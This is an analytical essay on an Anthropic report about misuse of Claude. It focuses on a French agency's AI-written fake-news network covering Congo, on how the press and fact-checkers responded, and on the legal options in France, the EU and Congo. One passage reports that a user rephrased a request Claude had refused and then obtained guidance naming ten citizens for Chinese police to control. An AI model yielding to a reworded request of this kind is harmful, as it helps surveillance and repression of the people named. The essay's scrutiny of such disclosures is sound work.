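Nobody outside Anthropic can read the prompts its report relies on, so readers have to trust that the company identified the right customer, understood what the customer was doing and described it fairly. Anthropic also decides which cases to make public, and has a commercial interest in the choice. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and some of the companies it accused of distillation are its competitors.

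In its November 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of a Chinese hacking campaign, but it published no indicators that other security teams could use to search their own systems for traces of the hackers. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont in Britain, criticised the omission. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that hackers could get such good results from models that often refused or frustrated everybody else. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had said that the hackers made thousands of requests per second, to say that they made thousands of requests, often several per second.

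None of this showed that the campaign was invented. Tentler's objection is fairly weak, since hackers who lie to a model and keep trying may well get more out of it than ordinary users. Beaumont's is stronger, because indicators would have let others check Anthropic's claims.

The September 2026 report partly addresses Beaumont's objection, but its indicators vary a lot in quality. For the Malaysian platform, Anthropic lists domains, server addresses, code repositories and fake accounts. For the Bangladeshi operation, it lists a person, some scripts and the format of the fabricated stories, and an outsider can hardly look these up. The list of websites and X accounts for the LKM case is among the more useful, but outsiders can't use it to confirm that LKM Company was the operator.

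Other organisations had independently investigated parts of some cases. Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product from the firm S2T in 2023, and Anthropic found that a customer was building something very similar with Claude. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a method that Russian hackers in another case had used to attack hotel guests. The Central African case also has support from outside Anthropic, but the LKM case does not.

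Anthropic also included many details that were embarrassing to the company. When Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on people who might cause unrest, the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten citizens to control. In a biology case, the operator of a banned platform was back within days. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left these details out, so deliberate distortion is less likely, but Anthropic's investigators could still have made honest mistakes.

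The influence cases appear to contain at least one mistake. In its summary of trends, Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". But in the case itself, which concerns the United Arab Emirates, it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The difference matters because Anthropic rated the operation Category Three for lack of evidence that it had gone further. If Anthropic had published the speakers' names or the text, anyone could have checked whether the testimony was delivered, because the council broadcasts its sessions.

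Outsiders will find it harder to check how Anthropic chose its cases. Anthropic says the nine influence operations came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none from the United States, its home market. American operators may prefer other models, Anthropic may look for them less, or it may have found some and judged them less interesting. Anthropic doesn't say how many influence operations it stopped in total, which would show how selective it was.

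Anthropic did publish something of this kind in biology. It searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because it did not claim they meant any harm and naming them could put them at risk. Anthropic presumably felt surer of LKM Company's intentions, since it named the advertising agency. But a mistaken accusation could seriously damage the agency too, and the agency cannot respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

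### What the press picked out

The international press paid far more attention to hackers, weapons and viruses than to Congo. CyberScoop, an American cybersecurity news site, opened with Anthropic's argument that AI had taken away the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. It highlighted the Russian espionage campaign, a group of Chinese students who used Claude to find security flaws, and break-ins by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters.

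The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, mentions two other subjects. The article's summary mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen and names Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the Chinese companies accused of distillation. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a general news story with a section on the request for help making a virus more harmful. The story also mentioned Anthropic's planned share sale and the resignation two days earlier of one of its researchers, who thought AI companies were not acting responsibly.

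This was a reasonable order of importance. The hackers had stolen real data, and the virus research could in principle endanger a great many people, whereas hardly anybody seems to have read the fake newspapers. Anthropic had also put hacking first in its report. But the LKM case needed outside checking more than most, and it was hard to check. In the hacking cases, reporters could ask the victims what had happened. In the LKM case, they would have had to trace a French company without its registration number and look through 70 obscure websites in about 20 languages.

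## September to December 2026: the response in Congo and the use of such disclosures there

African readers learned about the network mainly from short articles in French, which appeared within days of Anthropic's report. The most detailed known account came from RFI, which has a large radio audience in Congo. PressAfrik republished it around 13 September, three days after the disclosure.

### The news in Africa

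RFI picked five countries from the report: Congo, the Central African Republic, Kenya, Sudan and Mali. Its two sentences on Congo cover the 318 articles and their slant, the fake sites and X accounts, and LKM Company and its unidentified clients.

RFI's summary is fair for its length, but it omits some important findings. It leaves out the network's total of 8,913 articles, so readers can't see that Congo accounted for less than 4% of the output. It also doesn't mention that most of the content drew little response, or that Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network. Without that last finding, readers who learn that unknown clients were behind articles supporting Kinshasa will probably suspect Kinshasa.

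RFI also wrote that more than 250 fake accounts had amplified the 318 articles, but Anthropic described only clusters within those accounts as promoting content about Congo. Those clusters could total a few dozen accounts.

*L'IA Claude d'Anthropic détournée pour des opérations d'influence dans cinq pays africains* (Bella, 2026), published by the news site Africa Presse on 13 September, covered the same five countries and called the report "accablant" (damning). The headline describes all five cases as influence operations, although the Malian case was about surveillance.

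Two days later, *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude* (Traoré, 2026) was devoted to Mali. It opens by reporting that Malian intelligence was apparently using Claude to monitor 25 million SIM cards from the country's three mobile operators. In fact, Claude had helped a consultant build the system but doesn't run it, so a Malian reader could wrongly conclude from the article that Anthropic was able to turn the surveillance off.

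These are ordinary slips for journalists summarising a long technical report in a hurry, but they matter more than usual because readers without English had few other sources.

Brazilians got a different account of the network. Six days before the first round of Brazil's general election, Batista put the total at 8,913 articles and named Brazil among the targets.

The reaction inside Congo is harder to trace. By 19 October, Tolerance.ca was carrying the headline about Congolese journalists who had never heard of the operation. Actualite.cd, a leading Congolese news site, does not appear to have covered the case. It is unclear whether the fact-checkers Congo Check and Balobaki Check, the press-freedom group Journaliste en danger, the journalists' union UNPC, the media regulator CSAC or the governments in Kinshasa and Kigali commented on it.

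### What Congolese fact-checkers were handling

Radio Okapi, the UN-backed station, has a fact-checking programme called *Les Faits sont sacrés* ("Facts are sacred"). Its team examined a photograph that went viral on Facebook on 12 and 13 July 2026. The picture appeared to show Miguel Masaisai, who was making a bicycle journey called "Pedals for Peace", travelling in a lorry. People who shared it suggested that he wasn't cycling the route. Radio Okapi's *Pedals for peace* (2026) reports that someone had manipulated the photo with AI. The recording's file name contains the date 14 July, so the team may have had an answer within two days, but the station didn't post it online until 20 July.

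That picture carried a simple accusation against one man that people could understand without reading anything, and it spread widely without newspapers, invented reporters or search rankings. The LKM network published thousands of articles and apparently achieved nothing similar.

Another picture, directly about the war, seemed to show Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, in a military uniform with an M23 logo. According to *Incident 1098* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, the fact-checking organisation PesaCheck found no credible source for the image, which was reportedly AI-generated.

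The picture was false, but the idea behind it was close to the UN experts' findings on Rwanda's control of M23. A fact-checker who writes only "false" under the image may leave some readers thinking that Rwanda has no part in the rebellion, so the check also has to report the better evidence of Rwanda's role.

The LKM articles would have been even harder to fact-check. A fact-checker who checked every claim in one might have found nothing false, because the deception was about who wrote the article and who owned the newspaper. Uncovering that is closer to investigative reporting than to checking a viral photo, and takes much longer.

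Showing that AI had written the text would not have been enough either. Software that claims to recognise AI writing makes mistakes, and real Congolese journalists have reasons to use AI too. On 20 October 2026 LARSICOM, a Kinshasa laboratory that studies information and communication, presented Lisungi AI (from the Lingala word for help), an AI assistant for the country's journalists and researchers. Radio Okapi's *Le LARSICOM lance « Lisungi AI »* (2026) reports that the laboratory's president, Pierre N'sana Bitentu, urged journalists to use the tool with rigour and discernment. As more genuine newsrooms adopt such tools, AI-sounding prose will become weaker evidence that a newspaper is fake.

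Radio Okapi's website has a *désinformation* page, which collects its stories on the subject, and news bulletins in five languages. This gives the station an advantage over most fact-checking websites, because it can correct a rumour on the air in the language in which people heard it.

A small team choosing between the bicycle photo and an unread article about mineral deals should probably start with the photo. Thousands of people might already have believed it, and publicly correcting an article that nobody has opened can bring it its first readers. The same reasoning makes it easy for a network like LKM's to go unexamined for months, because no single article becomes urgent.

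### What a newsroom could do with the disclosure

A reporter in Kinshasa could have found the network's Congo page and suspected it, but would have had little reason to connect it with a fake local newspaper for Brazilians. The most useful part of the disclosure for a Congolese newsroom is therefore that it shows these 70 sites belong to one network.

With the domains, Congolese journalists could do some things better than Anthropic's investigators. They could search their own archives for stories that quoted or copied the sites. They could ask around about the reporters named on the Congo articles, and ask the UNPC, which issues press cards, whether it had heard of them. Somebody might recognise the person behind the "digital army" account, or a politician's favourite phrase in one of the articles. Such local knowledge might help them identify the client more than further study of the web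 hosting would.

They would need the articles for that, so they would need the full list of domains and archived copies of any sites that have since closed. Anthropic published only a sample and doesn't explain who can get the full list or how to request it.

Global Witness' report on the accounts defending Dan Gertler was more useful in this respect. The version republished by allAfrica quotes the replies themselves, including one that called it "immoral" to deprive Congo of resources through unfair sanctions. Congolese readers can compare that sentence with others they see on X and decide whether it sounds like a real activist. Global Witness also described the July 2025 activity before the end of 2025.

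Anthropic took almost a year to disclose the network. During that time, reporters covering the Washington accords and the fighting over Uvira could have used a warning that fake newspapers were also publishing articles about the conflict. By September 2026, they could only look for damage already done.

Secrecy was reasonable during the investigation but less necessary after the ban. Anthropic could then have given the domains to a few Congolese editors in confidence and saved the full account for its report. It may have shared them this way, but it does not mention doing so.

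The language barrier would have been much easier to remove. Anthropic wrote its report in English, and Congo's official language is French. The report's section on LKM is about as long as a newspaper feature, so Claude could have translated it for a few cents, and a French-speaking employee could have checked it in an hour. The operators had used Claude to publish in about 20 languages. Lingala or Tshiluba would have needed more care, because AI models are trained on much less text in those languages.

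A separate page for the case would also have helped, because an African editor could find it, link to it and translate it whole. OpenAI included the "Stop News" operation in a longer report in October 2025 and also gave it its own web page.

### A finding without a client

Without the client's name, Congolese readers can do less with the information. If they knew, for example, that a mining company had paid for the articles, they could judge that company's other statements differently, and members of parliament could ask about its contracts. The name of an obscure agency in France is much less useful to them.

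The disclosure could also be misused. A Rwandan official could cite the 318 articles as proof that the Congolese government buys propaganda, and a Congolese official could cite the sentence about no government direction as proof of innocence. The evidence supports neither claim, and neither government is known to have used the disclosure this way.

Real journalists could also suffer from the uncertainty. Congo has many small news sites, some strongly pro-government, and after a disclosure like this a rival can accuse any of them of belonging to a French fake news network. The full list of domains would settle most of those accusations quickly. This seems a better reason to publish it than the help it might give researchers, and there are few reasons not to. The operators already know their own addresses. Anthropic may worry about sending visitors to the sites, but it could publish the list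 in the same broken format it used for the sample.

Such disclosures are also limited to what the company can see. Anthropic sees the text that customers ask Claude to produce, so it will miss a rumour that someone records on a phone and sends to a WhatsApp group. It can see radio propaganda only when the scriptwriters use Claude, as they did in the Central African Republic. An AI company's reports will therefore tend to show campaigns that rely on a lot of written text, often in European languages, and those are not the campaigns most likely to reach a village in South Kivu.

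The reports still have some use for Congo, but the cases that AI companies publish are not a reliable guide to the false information that most Congolese encounter.

Outside groups can also alert AI companies, as All Eyes on Wagner did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Central African operation. Congolese reporters who notice a suspicious website could send its address to the companies, which might be able to match the text with a customer. This would work best if the companies named a contact who reads French and replies to messages.

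### Who received the list

Anthropic says it shared the LKM indicators to support action by "other industry partners". In the Russian state-media case, it says it shared indicators with "industry and research partners". The difference may just be loose wording, but read literally, the first phrase would leave out universities, fact-checkers and newsrooms in the LKM case, where outside checking was most necessary. Anthropic doesn't name any recipients of the LKM indicators, in Africa or elsewhere.

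Meta was more specific about who received and acted on its findings about a Russian network that targeted sub-Saharan Africa. According to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, Meta closed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages and passed its findings to OpenAI, which investigated and removed the network from its own service.

African organisations often seem to be missing when governments and experts share what they know about such operations. *Défis et opportunités de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report on AI and the fight against information manipulation by the French agency VIGINUM, lists contributions from the EU's diplomatic service, from government bodies in Sweden, Canada and Britain, and from the fact-checking organisations Lupa in Brazil and Full Fact in Britain. None of the contributors is African, although Africa is one of the main places where France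 and Russia compete for influence.

Even with the full list, a Congolese newsroom would have to pay somebody to go through 70 sites. Foreign donors pay for much of this kind of work in Africa, and the largest, the United States, has withdrawn. Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media worldwide in 2025, before the Trump administration froze foreign aid that January and then closed the US Agency for International Development. Meta announced the same month that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States. It kept its programme elsewhere at the time, but organisations in other countries could see how suddenly that income could end.

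France still funds media abroad. Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, the foreign ministry's director of communication, told a committee of the French National Assembly that the ministry supports media to make societies more resilient. Much of this support goes through Canal France International, its media development agency. The support is for journalism in general, and there is no sign that any of it has gone towards examining the LKM network. Radio Okapi has a different problem, because its future depends partly on that of the UN peacekeeping mission.

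An AI company that discloses an operation in a poor country could pay for some of the follow-up. A few thousand dollars, a trivial sum for Anthropic, would pay a small team of Congolese journalists for a month. The company would have to give up control over what they published, or the journalists would be no more independent than its own investigators.

### Authorities in France

LKM Company is in France, so French authorities are in the best position to act. No French authority is publicly known to have opened an investigation of the company, but this is weak evidence that none has, since French criminal investigations are normally secret. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate" in the cases it disrupted, but doesn't say whether it shared anything about LKM with French authorities.

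Viginum is the agency with the most relevant expertise. A 2021 decree gives it the task of detecting and describing foreign digital interference, which is narrowly defined. The operation must involve a foreign state or other foreign entity, deliberately spread plainly inaccurate or misleading claims on a large scale by artificial or automated means, and be liable to harm France's fundamental interests.

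The LKM network fits the part about automation very well. Whether it fits the part about foreign involvement depends on the client, whom nobody has named. The articles on Congo would also have to threaten French interests, which is doubtful. The articles aimed at French readers seem more likely to do so, particularly if any of them concerned an election.

Viginum investigates operations with private links. In March 2026 it detected a network of websites and social media accounts that attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and several of its candidates before the municipal elections. Viginum named the operation Rokh Solis, and its report has sections on links with an Israeli business angel and on the harm to France's fundamental interests.

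An operation that Viginum investigated earlier targeted Africans and resembles the LKM case more closely. Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that Viginum found several fake news outlets that a web marketing company had "likely" run as a subcontractor of African Initiative, a Russian news agency. The sites carried several thousand articles, mostly on subjects like cinema, sport and music, apparently so that other sites would link to them. Dozens of automated accounts spread the links on blogs.

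Much the same arrangement best explains LKM's Congo articles. The case shows that Viginum has the skills to examine such a network and is willing to do so when the audience is African. But in that case Viginum could point to a Russian organisation behind the subcontractor. Viginum also has no power to fine anyone or close a website, so even after a damning report, it would be up to prosecutors or the platforms to act.

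If the sites lacked the required legal notices, French prosecutors could act under a 2004 law on the digital economy without finding a foreign client. The law requires anyone who publishes a website professionally to identify the publisher on it, with an address and, for a company, a registration number, and to name a responsible editor. An individual who breaks this rule risks a year in prison and a €75,000 fine, and a company can face a fine of €375,000. Anthropic doesn't say what legal notices the 70 sites carried, but naming LKM Company as the publisher of each would have made it hard for them to pass as independent newsrooms.

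The offence would be the same whether the articles were true or false, and whether or not anyone had paid for them. Prosecutors would still have to prove that LKM was the publisher, and the defence could dispute whether the offence covers sites meant entirely for foreign readers.

France's 1881 press law would be much harder to use. It punishes false news, but the prosecution must show that the publisher acted in bad faith and that the story disturbed the public peace or was likely to. Few of the articles seem to have had enough readers for that. The 2018 law against the manipulation of information lets a judge order the removal of false claims within 48 hours, but only in the three months before certain French elections.

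The journalists whose work the network rewrote might also have a copyright claim. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so a publisher would have to show that Claude's version kept enough of the original expression. If the operators told Claude to change the wording thoroughly, as they had reason to do for search engines, they may have made the case harder to win.

### European rules and Congolese readers

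Most of the European Union's rules on online manipulation protect people in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections in the EU. The European Commission could ask X about fake accounts that targeted French voters, but would have less basis for asking about those that targeted Congolese voters.

The same law could still help, because since October 2025 it has let approved researchers request some data that platforms don't publish, if they are studying risks in the EU. A team that examined the network's French outlets might learn more about the operators, and much of that would apply to the Congo page because the same people ran it. X may resist, though. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

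Since 10 October 2025, EU rules have also required political advertisements to carry a label naming the sponsor. These rules would cover paid articles meant to influence a French election, but probably not articles about a Congolese mineral deal.

The EU's AI Act is more useful to Congolese readers than either of these. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule covers companies established in the EU, wherever their readers are, so it would bind a French agency that published for Kinshasa. But it was due to apply only from 2 August 2026. Anthropic banned the LKM account by the end of that month at the latest, so nearly all the articles came before the rule was due to apply.

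The exception could also be easy to abuse, since an agency could have an employee glance at each article and call it editorial review. That defence would be awkward for LKM because the editors and reporters named on the sites were invented, and the company would first have to admit that it was the publisher.

Sanctions are a remote possibility. The EU sanctioned African Initiative in December 2024 under measures against Russian destabilisation. The EU's sanctions over the war in eastern Congo mainly target people who fuel the violence or profit from it. Nothing published about LKM Company comes close to meeting the criteria for either set of sanctions.

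### The Congolese authorities

Congo has laws that could apply in theory. Its digital code, adopted in March 2023, provides for up to six months in prison for starting or passing on false information about someone online. The CSAC, the media regulator, can suspend outlets. But the company, its staff and probably its records are in France, so a Congolese prosecutor would need French cooperation to make much progress.

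The government also has little incentive to ask for it. The articles supported its position, and an investigation might lead to a minister, a party donor or a business with ties to the presidency. The CSAC's record doesn't suggest it would pursue the matter against the government's wishes. In June 2025 it banned Congolese media from reporting on the activities of Joseph Kabila, the former president who had turned against Tshisekedi.

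Congolese journalists have good reason to be wary of stronger laws against false news. In September 2023 police arrested Stanis Bujakera, deputy editor of Actualite.cd, over an article in the magazine Jeune Afrique that linked military intelligence to the killing of an opposition politician. The article didn't carry his name. In March 2024 a court sentenced him to six months in prison on charges that included spreading false information, and he left prison the next day because he had already served the time.

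A reporter who unknowingly repeated one of the LKM network's stories could face the same kind of charge, while the people who wrote the prompts were thousands of kilometres away. The French rule on naming a website's publisher therefore looks like the best place to start. It makes the company that ran the sites responsible, and prosecutors could first check archived copies of the pages where the legal notices should have been.
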